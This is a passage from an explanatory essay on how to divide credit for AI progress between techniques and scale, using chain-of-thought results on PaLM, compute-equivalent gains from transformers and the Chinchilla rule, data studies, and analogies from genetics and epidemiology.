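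Scientists often try to avoid the difficulty by using analysis of variance, which instead splits the differences within a population into parts associated with each factor and a part associated with their interaction. Lewontin objected that scientists who do this are answering a different question, and that their answer is "local", meaning it depends on which combinations are common in the population.

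For example, suppose many people use PaLM on GSM8K, half of those at each model size use chain-of-thought prompts, and each person gets the matching one of PaLM's four scores in the first table. The share of the variance in scores associated with each factor then depends on how many of them use the 540B model.

| Share of people using PaLM 540B | Technique | Size | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
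| 10% | 2% | 72% | 26% |
| 50% | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| 90% | 70% | 22% | 8% |

Each combination of model and prompt performs the same in every row. When few people have the large model, hardly anyone benefits from worked steps, so the technique explains almost none of the variation. It explains most of the variation when nearly everyone has the large model.

Analysis of variance also can't be used to predict how the total variance will change if one source of variation disappears. When 10% of people use PaLM 540B, size accounts for 72% of a total variance of 136. If everyone else switched to PaLM 540B, size would no longer vary, but the total variance would rise to 380 because the prompt would make a difference of 39 points for everyone.

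Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which gives the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The equivalent here is a table of scores for every size and prompt, which lets us calculate the effect of any change. Giving each cause a single percentage discards this information. The percentages describe the causes well only when their effects add up, and Lewontin saw no reason to expect that in general.

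### When attributable shares exceed 100%

Epidemiologists ask how many cases of a disease would not have occurred without a given cause. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives an example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who neither smoke nor drink, there is 1 case per 100,000 people a year. The rate is 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both.

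If the people who both smoke and drink had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk alcohol, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of 12, or 67%. The percentages add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes and count towards each. Rothman and Greenland point out that such a sum has no upper limit. One cause can therefore explain much of a disease even when others already explain most of it.

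These rates also show that changing the scale doesn't solve the problem. Smoking multiplies the rate by four and drinking by three, with or without the other, so the two causes interact on an additive scale but not on a multiplicative one. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025), a medical review, makes the same distinction. Even though the causes don't interact on the multiplicative scale, the attributable percentages still add up to more than 100%.

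The same calculation works for correct answers. Without worked steps, PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K would fall from 56.9% to 17.9%, so 68.5% of its correct answers are attributable to the technique. With worked steps but only 8B parameters, PaLM would score 4.1%, so 92.8% are attributable to size. These shares add up to 161%, so one can attribute most of the correct answers to either factor, but can't then attribute the rest to the other.

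Many individual problems must have needed both the technique and the large model to be solved. Wei and colleagues always had each model choose the most likely next token, so its answer to a question was fixed for a given prompt. PaLM 540B with a chain of thought solved 56.9% of the problems, and the three other combinations of size and prompt solved at most 26.9% between them (4.9 + 4.1 + 17.9). At least 30.0% of the problems were therefore solved only by PaLM 540B with a chain of thought.

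The true figure could be anywhere from 30.0% to 56.9%, and the four scores aren't enough to narrow it down. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, explain why with an example of two people, which can be adapted to a test with two problems. Suppose that either the technique or the larger model is enough to solve problem A, while problem B needs both. The score is 0% with neither, 50% with either one and 100% with both. The scores show no interaction, even though problem B needs both. They would be the same if A needed only the technique and B needed only the larger model. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the results for each problem.

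Rothman and Greenland also describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in fowl that have particular genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed but feeds some birds white corn, concludes that it comes from the diet. In the same way, a laboratory that used only PaLM 540B would attribute every difference in its scores to the prompt, and one that always used chain of thought would attribute every difference to size. Each explanation would be correct for that laboratory's own results but would not generalise beyond them.

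### Questions that do have answers

A defender of these methods can reply that a local or averaged effect does answer a narrower question. Suppose a company sends half of its mathematics problems, which resemble those in GSM8K, to PaLM 8B and half to PaLM 540B. Switching every prompt to chain of thought would raise overall accuracy by 19.1 points. This gain is the technique's Shapley value, and here it is a prediction the company could check. The gain would be 35.0 points if the company sent 90% of the problems to the large model, and 3.2 points if it sent only 10%.

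The reply is sound, and even Lewontin accepted part of it. He allowed that analysis of variance can legitimately be used to predict how fast selection could change a population, which does depend on the population's present mix. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case, but argues that one may still account for more of the variation in a population. However, it considers analysis of variance a poor measure of this and proposes another.

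A Shapley value can also be useful when people simply need a rule. If a company had one team working on prompts and another building larger models, the two could agree in advance to divide a bonus this way. They would have to agree on the starting model as well, since that choice could move most of the bonus from one team to the other. (Researchers have made similar estimates for the whole field, and these depend on a starting point too.)

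Even so, the 37% figure doesn't apply to chain of thought in general. But we can ask how much the technique adds to a particular model, and how much a larger model adds when the technique is already in use, and answer both without a rule for sharing credit.

For PaLM on GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting makes no clear difference at 8B parameters. It adds 20.3 points at 62B and 39.0 at 540B, with standard errors below 2 points. With chain of thought, moving from 8B to 62B adds 25.8 points and moving from 62B to 540B adds another 27.0. With the ordinary prompt, the same increases in size add only 4.7 and 8.3 points.

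These figures are enough for most practical decisions. Someone using PaLM 62B with an ordinary prompt would gain more by adding worked steps, which raises the score to 29.9%, than by switching to a model almost nine times larger with the same prompt, which raises it to 17.9%. Someone using PaLM 8B should get a larger model before adding worked steps.

How much of a gain is due to the technique rather than to size depends on the exact version of the technique, since LaMDA 137B's gain on GSM8K varied with the wording of the worked examples.

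## Training innovations whose benefit grows with compute

Some changes to pretraining also bring far larger gains at large scale than at small scale. Researchers usually measure such changes by their compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. For example, if the old method needs 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs and the new one needs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, the gain is 5×.

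### Why the gain can grow

When developers divide their compute sensibly between parameters and training text, loss falls with training compute C roughly as

L = L<sub>∞</sub> + a × C<sup>−α</sup>.

As before, L<sub>∞</sub> is a floor. The scaling exponent α determines how fast the loss approaches it. An innovation that lowers a but leaves α unchanged saves the same factor of compute at every budget, while one that raises α saves a larger factor as budgets grow. Setting the losses of the old and new methods equal gives

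gain = (a<sub>old</sub> / a<sub>new</sub>)<sup>1/α<sub>old</sub></sup> × C<sup>(α<sub>new</sub> / α<sub>old</sub>) − 1</sup>,

where C is the compute spent on the new method. If the two exponents are equal, C has a power of zero and the gain is constant.

The main example is the change from LSTMs to transformers. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that was a standard design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated a scaling exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. These values imply that the transformer's advantage, measured as how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match its performance, is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power of about 0.39. The advantage therefore grows by a factor of 2.4 with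 each tenfold increase in compute and by about 15 with a thousandfold increase.

If the fitted curves held at much smaller budgets, they would cross near 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs, and the LSTM would be better below that point. Even the tiny models of the early 2020s took millions of times more compute to train, so the transformer is better at every useful size.

### Testing the innovations one at a time

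Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho and co-authors (2024) reached that estimate by analysing hundreds of language models.

The team started with a transformer of 3.6M parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest reduction in compute, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalization from after each layer's computation to before it. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A newer optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, reduced compute by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of the adjustments made less than a 5%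 difference in compute.

These savings overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted total of 21.7×, but the modern transformer was only 7.9× more efficient than the LSTM. The researchers suggest that the parts of a modern model work well together, so replacing one with an older version lowers efficiency by more than that part's share of the total gain. Published estimates for three innovations they did not test (better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs) raise the total to about 76×, still far below 22,000×.

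The team then trained transformers of 1.6M to 29M parameters and LSTMs of 1.6M to 20.5M on the same web text. The transformer's advantage rose from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4. A transformer with four components changed back to early versions had almost the same scaling exponent as the modern one (0.089 and 0.093), so those refinements reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at any scale.

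### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The other scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and co-authors recommended putting most of any increase into parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022, Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model the team trained with it.

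Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule. It gives about 1.0× at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, 1.9× at 10<sup>21</sup> and 7.3× at 10<sup>23</sup>. The older rule worked well at the scale where Kaplan and co-authors tested it and wasted compute only when developers applied it to much larger budgets. Later researchers attributed the mistake partly to the small models used in the 2020 experiments.

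The next table shows the team's reconstruction of progress since the LSTM for a model trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, the amount they give for a typical notable model of 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column uses logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using the 2020 rule | 352× | 72% |
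| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other innovations included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the log gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and co-authors' estimate. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

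No model in these experiments had more than 30M parameters. The largest runs took on the order of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs, so the 2023 figures extend the fitted curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated total gain. With the losses at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs unchanged, the total would fall from 3,360× to 485× if the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860× if it were 25% larger. In either case, most of the gain would still come from the two scale-dependent changes, so that conclusion is more secure than the total.

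The LSTM's exponent may also be too low. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better training settings might narrow the LSTM's gap with the transformer. The size of the Chinchilla gain depends on how many developers followed the 2020 rule, which is unclear for many models. The team also ran no experiments on training data, which many researchers think strongly affects scaling exponents.

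### One series of models, two rates of progress

When a technique's benefit grows with compute, the measured speed of progress depends on which older method it is compared with, just as the credit for chain of thought depended on the starting model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design, each trained with more compute than the last. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2×, so the yearly progress by that comparison is zero.

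Both figures are correct. The 63% comes entirely from rising compute, which increases the transformer's existing advantage over the LSTM each year. A developer who already uses ordinary transformers gains only a one-time factor of two by switching to the new design. A long record of exponential progress against an old baseline is therefore poor evidence that current methods are improving.

### Shapley values for the whole field

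Ho and co-authors had also used Shapley values to estimate how much of the improvement in language models came from compute and how much from algorithms. They attributed 60% to 95% to growing compute and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. In their main statistical model, an algorithmic improvement was equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale.

The share of progress credited to algorithms depends on whether a developer adopts them before or after increasing compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the innovations together increase compute efficiency about 20-fold at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Suppose a developer starts with an LSTM at the smaller scale and ends with a modern transformer at the larger one. An LSTM would need 9.6 orders of magnitude more compute than the first one used to match the final model. Algorithms contribute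 13% of those orders of magnitude if the developer adopts them before increasing compute, and 37% if the developer adopts them afterwards.

The Shapley value for algorithms is the average, 25%. This is within the range that Ho and co-authors reported, but it doesn't predict how much the innovations would help any given developer. The innovations reduce the compute needed by a factor of 20 for a developer with the small budget and by a factor of thousands for one with the large budget.

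### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the effect of training data, which the LSTM experiments had left out. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

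Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipe as mostly independent. At one compute budget, the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variance in scores (unrelated to the 88% above). The gains overlap more when measured in compute. Using the 2025 data and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44×. As with the PaLM scores, whether two factors appear to interact depends on the measurement scale.

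Model design may still matter a lot at the frontier, even though the gain from recipes is small. Patel and Han argue that it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping long training runs stable and fitting large models into memory. Instability and memory limits are rarely a problem at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs. Data filtering may instead help small models more, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Large models have capacity to spare and need far more text than a strict filter leaves.

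Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress might come from better data. It also argues that much of the gain in field-wide estimates might come from scaling up a few scale-dependent changes rather than from a steady supply of new ideas.

### What small experiments miss

Testing an idea on small models takes little compute. Gundlach and colleagues finished their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs. But testing at only one small size can lead researchers to reject an idea that would help larger models. In Patel and Han's experiments, models trained on the Pile, a 2020 text collection, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of web pages. The Pile includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, which probably help little with easy questions in everyday English.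 But OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake it once models need more text than that.

Small experiments can also make a poor choice look good. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, the 2020 rule for allocating compute was as efficient as the Chinchilla rule, so a researcher working only at that scale would have had no reason to replace it.

Testing an idea at several sizes helps because the trend can matter more than the gain at any one size. Suppose one innovation saves 1.5× at every budget, while another saves only 1.1× at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs but improves as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, the second would save about 39×. Such projections are very rough, as the range from 485× to 35,860× shows, so a developer would still need a large run to measure the actual saving. Developers with large budgets therefore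 gain more from scale-dependent ideas and are more likely to discover them.

### Forecasts for a world with limited compute

Suppose a company finds that its algorithms become three times as efficient each year while its training runs also grow. If the gain comes from new ideas that work equally well at every scale, it can continue after the company stops adding compute, for as long as researchers keep finding such ideas. If it comes from older ideas whose benefit rises with compute, it will stop when compute stops growing. The yearly figure is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from it alone whether the gain would continue without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulation or limits on energy or chips could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

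Whether AI systems could accelerate AI research without more hardware depends partly on how much algorithmic progress relies on growing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists its past reliance on growing compute among the reasons to doubt a self-sustaining acceleration. But that reliance may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. While compute budgets were growing quickly, developers had good reason to choose ideas that work best at large scale. With a fixed budget, they would have reason to look for ideas that work best at that budget, and might find more of them than the record suggests.

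This reply gets some support from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, the 1.5B-parameter model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They attribute the drop to better algorithms. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so training time can fall a lot even when the target stays small and fixed. The figure isn't directly comparable with the reconstruction from LSTMs, which covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out gains from data.

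Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of progress but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare models only months or a year apart. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs to match the second model, so the 2026 algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. For a forecast with fixed compute, the company should instead run the 2026 algorithms with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs to match that model, the relevant gain is 2.5 times.

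The first method overstates the gain by a factor of 1.3 in this example. If the new algorithms' advantage depended on scale as much as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, the method would overstate the gain by a factor of about 1.5 when compute tripled, which is still moderate. Over a period in which compute grew a millionfold, the factor would be about 200. Davidson's argument is therefore strong for estimates that compare each model with its recent predecessor, but not for estimates that compare current models with those of a decade ago. He is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data.

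### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

Four days before Davidson's post, OpenAI had released part of the relevant data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

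The break might come from better algorithms, better data, larger training runs or a combination. In a forum comment (*gw's Shortform*), gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research continued. On this account, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of improvements and a large stock of unused compute within a few months, without needing a sudden burst of ideas. If some of those improvements were scale-dependent, the larger runs would also have increased their benefit, and the combined gains would appear in the loss curve as a single drop.

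Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that the figures may not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He doubts that the curve's shape is an artifact, though, and the tokenizer change came well before 2026. He adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of that progress came from training after pretraining.

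Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and he also warns that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A loss curve alone also can't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger runs. OpenAI could measure this by training a model with its newest methods and the same compute it used for an older model, as in Davidson's second calculation.

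## Arguments for crediting the idea, the scale, or neither alone

Comparing old and new methods at the same compute measures what the new ones add at that scale. People who credit a gain to an idea or to scale usually also care about which came first, which was harder to get, and what would have happened without one or the other.

The argument for scale has three premises:

1. Small models gain nothing from the technique, so the technique can't produce the gain by itself.
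2. Simple methods produce new abilities once researchers give them enough compute.
3. Someone would soon have found the technique anyway.

The first premise fits many of the 2022 results but doesn't support crediting scale over the idea. Without worked steps, PaLM 540B also misses most of the gain, so size alone can't produce it either. The argument therefore depends on the other two premises.

### Simple methods and more compute

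The best-known case for the second premise is *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton (2019), a reinforcement learning researcher. The essay argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but the complexity it adds makes it harder for a method to benefit from more computation.

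Sutton wrote before GPT-3 and doesn't discuss prompting. The two kinds of method he recommends, search and learning, are themselves ideas, so his essay is an argument about which ideas to pursue. Chain-of-thought prompting fits that argument only partly. It lets the model do more computation before it answers, which Sutton would favor, but it uses eight handwritten solutions, which are human knowledge about how to solve problems and which he would expect other methods to replace. The success of reinforcement learning for reasoning fits his argument better, because this method keeps the extra computation and can do without the handwritten solutions.

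The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) applied similar reasoning to GPT-3 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, writing, "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come." According to the strong version of the hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they only need to train larger networks on more data. More sophisticated behavior will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks.

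Gwern's main evidence is in-context learning, and he suggests how size could produce it. A large network contains many possible sub-models. Those that memorize examples learn fastest, but GPT-3's training text contains too many sums to memorize, so a sub-model that can add eventually predicts better. Similarly, a sub-model that can pick up new tasks beats one that has to learn each task separately. Gwern thought GPT-2 was probably too small for this, or hadn't trained for long enough.

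The hypothesis assumes that someone has already found an architecture that scales. Gwern considered this a minor condition because he thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked too and that transformers mostly added efficiency. Later evidence suggests it matters more. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that an LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute as a transformer at the scale of a typical notable model of 2023. A gain that large can determine whether anyone can afford to train the model.

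The second premise also fits in-context learning, which nobody designed, better than it fits step-by-step reasoning. Large models didn't start writing out their reasoning just because they were large; people still had to find a prompt that made them do it. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on step-by-step prompting, people rarely write out their reasoning this way in ordinary text, so a base model tends to answer at once unless a prompt steers it.

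More recent claims for scale are narrower. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers advised others to test reinforcement learning on sufficiently large models. They were treating scale as necessary, which doesn't rule out that the technique is necessary too.

### The Word in Context test

One episode involving the Word in Context test seems to favor scale especially clearly. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". Guessing gets half the answers right, and GPT-3 scored 49.4%, even with 32 examples in its prompt.

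Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design might make it hard for the model to compare two sentences, because it reads only from left to right and was trained only to predict the next token. They suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions, or one that learns by filling in missing text.

Wei and colleagues report that a larger model of the same kind passed without either change. Chinchilla had failed with about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs of training, but PaLM 540B, trained with five times as much compute, beat chance with a single example in the prompt. Wei and colleagues note that GPT-3's negative result might have suggested that scaling alone would never be enough.

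But a much smaller model can pass too. *Exploiting Language Model Prompts Using Similarity Measures* (Tabasi, Rezaee and Pilehvar, 2022) used RoBERTa-large, a model with about 355M parameters that processes text in both directions and was trained to fill in missing words. The method added "or" and a blank after the word being compared in each sentence, as in "The body or ___ of the car was badly rusted", then compared the model's internal representations of the two blanks. If these were similar enough, it classified the word as having the same meaning in both sentences.

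This method scored 70.2% with only 16 examples of each answer to set the cutoff, while ordinary fine-tuning of the same model scored 69.9% with 2,714 examples of each. Tabasi and colleagues concluded that earlier prompts had failed because they used the models badly, not because the models lacked the knowledge. How the blanks were compared also mattered, since a more common similarity measure scored only 63.6%.

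GPT-3 may also have been able to do the task. Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, had the original model write down what the word meant in each sentence before comparing the two meanings. With ten examples in the prompt, it scored 60%. According to *Re-Running Word in Context*, the notes published with the code, a developer at the same company had discovered this in 2020, well before PaLM.

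This result is weaker than the one for RoBERTa. Brockman used the public development questions, on which GPT-3 had scored 55.3% with an ordinary prompt before it fell to chance on the test itself. Two other prompt formats scored 57% and 55%. Brockman didn't test the original model with the same examples but without the definitions, so how much the definitions contributed is unknown. In a separate test of a later GPT-3 model without examples, writing out the meanings raised the score only from 59% to 61%.

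Scale was therefore one way to pass the test, but RoBERTa's result shows that it wasn't the only way. The result also gives some support to the original proposal, since RoBERTa has both features that Brown and colleagues suggested.

Tay, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) tested the proposal more directly in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*. They took finished PaLM models and briefly trained them further to fill in missing text, while letting them read the first part of each passage in both directions. They reused PaLM's training text, and the extra training for the 540B model took about 0.16% of the original compute.

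On some BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM performed at chance up to 62B parameters and beat chance only at 540B. After the extra training, models with 62B or even 8B parameters beat chance on some of these tasks, including one that involves checking claims against evidence. The 540B model also improved on most of them. Its score rose from 69.1% to 86.1% on a test of recognizing sarcasm, but fell from 92.3% to 86.5% on a test of logical sequences. Tay and colleagues changed the training task and the reading direction together, so it is unclear how much each contributed, but they did not change the number of parameters.

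### Would someone else have found the technique?

The history of step-by-step prompting gives some support to the third premise. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of GPT-3 and of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on it, discovered the technique in July 2020, only two months after OpenAI announced the model. GPT-3 usually failed when they asked it to multiply numbers directly, but it could succeed if they wrote a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem. Several groups later rediscovered the technique, which academics called "scratchpad" or "chain of thought".

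The general idea is older still. In 2017, Ling and co-authors collected the AQuA algebra problems and used them to train a network to write a rationale for each answer. A defender of scale can argue that the idea existed for years and became useful only when models were large enough.

That description fits prompting with eight examples, but not worked steps in general. A 6B model benefited from worked solutions in 2021 because Cobbe and co-authors fine-tuned it on thousands of them. Large models were necessary only for a version that needed almost no training data.

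Repeated discovery is also weaker evidence if the later groups had heard of the earlier ones. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's view that scientists who know a problem has an answer are halfway to finding it. If so, the first discovery made the later ones easier, and we can learn little from them about how long the field would have taken to find the idea without it.

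Large models were replaceable too. Within two years of GPT-3, other developers had built LaMDA 137B, Gopher 280B and PaLM 540B. If a prompt deserves less credit because someone else would probably have come up with a substitute, a particular large model should deserve less credit for the same reason.

Replaceability matters more for dividing credit between people than between causes. A surgeon who saves a patient is replaceable if an equally good colleague is on call, but the operation still saved the patient.

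### The same model with and without the technique

The argument for crediting the idea starts from a controlled comparison, in which changing only the prompt more than tripled PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K. The model's parameters, training data and training compute stayed the same, so the change of prompt caused the gain.

This is correct for that comparison, but the same reasoning also supports crediting scale. Moving from PaLM 8B to PaLM 540B with the same chain-of-thought prompt raises the score even more. Crediting the idea rather than scale therefore requires a reason to treat the model as the background and the prompt as the change.

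One possible reason to credit the idea is that the technique achieves what would otherwise take much more scale. Gwern guesses that on a five-step problem, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% might be worth more than a tenfold increase in model size with ordinary prompts. PaLM's results are consistent with this, since the 62B model with worked steps beat the 540B model without them.

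A defender of scale can reply that the prompt merely brought out an ability that PaLM 540B already had. That depends on what counts as having an ability. Someone who can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not mentally has the ability in one sense and lacks it in another. PaLM 540B could already solve those problems if having an ability means that some prompt could bring it out, but the prompt gave the model a new ability if only what it does in ordinary use counts.

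If "ability" includes what a model could do with a better prompt, that seems to support crediting scale, but it also weakens the evidence for size thresholds, because a low score never proves that no better prompt exists. GPT-3 seemed to lack the ability to do Word in Context until people tried different prompts. PaLM 8B might also have hidden abilities, in which case its threshold for chain of thought would apply only to the prompts that researchers had tried.

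For reinforcement learning, the comparison is harder to interpret because training changes the parameters and uses compute of its own. The best recent evidence for ideas comes from comparing models of the same size. Gandhi and colleagues' 3B Llama model caught up with a Qwen model of the same size after they trained it on examples of behaviors such as checking its work. Parameter count can't explain that gain, although a stronger model wrote some of the examples.

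### What people knew between 2020 and 2022

If the technique was the missing part, there should have been a period when the large model existed but its users couldn't get the gain. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and the chain-of-thought paper appeared in January 2022. Andy Matuschak puts the gap at 19 months in his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*. He sees it as a warning for AI safety because a public model turned out to be much more capable than people had thought, so tests before release may not reliably reveal what a model can do.

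The gap is less clear than those two dates suggest, because some users knew the trick within about two months. But until 2022 the field lacked a systematic study that used the same worked examples on models of many sizes, ruled out explanations such as extra tokens, and recorded which models got worse.

OpenAI was also changing the model. The GPT-3 175B in the chain-of-thought paper was a later release, so the 2020 version might have gained less. The dialogues from July 2020 are better evidence about the original model, but they are anecdotal.

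People who agree that the idea deserves the credit can therefore disagree about whose idea it was. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2026 article by Reisner, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*, whose title credits the users. The users showed that the trick could work, and the researchers established how much it helped and in which models, which a developer needs to know before relying on it.

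### Does the skill come from a larger teacher?

Some small models gain from working through steps, which seems to support crediting the idea. The usual reply is that they learned to do this from a larger model, so the gain still depends on scale. Li and colleagues' OPT-1.3B, for example, learned from reasoning that GPT-3 175B had written.

The reply is correct about that experiment, but OPT-1.3B was large enough to learn the skill once a large model had supplied good examples. When Li and colleagues had people compare the trained model's reasoning with that of a GPT-3 model about 100 times larger, they preferred the small model's in 47% of cases, which is not significantly different from half. The larger model still got more answers right on most of the tests.

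The teacher models' reasoning depended on a technique as well as on scale. GPT-3 wrote its reasoning in response to a prompt with worked examples, and DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning before distilling it. Using these models as teachers is therefore no reason to credit scale alone.

Small models have also improved without a larger teacher:

| Model | What helped it | Larger teacher? |
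|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, commonsense questions | Reasoning written by GPT-3 | Yes |
| 6B model, GSM8K | Worked solutions written by people | No |
| Small transformer, new labels for characters | Rarer and more varied characters that came in bursts | No |
| 6B model, MMLU and GSM8K | More training text | No, but more compute |
| PaLM 8B and 62B, some BIG-Bench tasks | Brief training on filling in missing text | No |

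The PaLM models are the strongest counterexample to the reply, because Tay and colleagues added no teacher, no new data and very little compute. The small transformer is also a clear case, though its task was artificial. The 6B model needed more training text and compute, so it supports the role of scale in the broad sense, but not the claim that more parameters are necessary.

The reply is more convincing for many of today's small reasoning models, such as the smaller Qwen3 models, whose scores can't show how well they would reason without help from larger models.

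### When technique and scale are complements

The third position is that neither deserves the credit alone, because technique and scale are complements, each increasing the benefit of the other. Wei and colleagues came close to this view in 2022 when they suggested treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables. More recently, Shen and colleagues objected that researchers mostly study reinforcement learning separately from the pretraining that precedes it, although the two worked together in their chess models.

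Gwern, who made the case for scale, writes in *NN Inner Monologue* that step-by-step prompting seems to work only in large models and that its benefit can grow with size. He also mentions "hidden scaling", where larger models do no better than smaller ones with an ordinary prompt but improve steadily with size when they write out their steps. Someone who tested only the ordinary prompt would conclude that scale didn't help with such a task.

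Technique and scale can also substitute for each other. On MATH-500, thinking mode helped the smallest Qwen3 model much more than the 32B model. Either a larger model or thinking mode was enough for most of the improvement, so it would be wrong to say that both were needed. Tay and colleagues quote the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "More is different" and add that different can also be more, since a different training task can provide some of the benefit of a larger model.

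A more radical version of the third position rejects the contrast between ideas and scale. Training a 540B model takes many ideas, including the transformer and methods for spreading the work over thousands of chips. Chain of thought also works partly by using more computation on each answer. On this view, dividing a gain between ideas and scale counts some things on both sides.

This objection is strongest for in-context learning, where it is unclear what the idea was. It is weaker for chain-of-thought prompting, because anyone can add or remove the worked steps while keeping the same model. "Idea" and "scale" may be too vague to classify all progress in AI, but an experiment can still test the effects of a specific prompt and a specific model.

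### Are all necessary causes equal?

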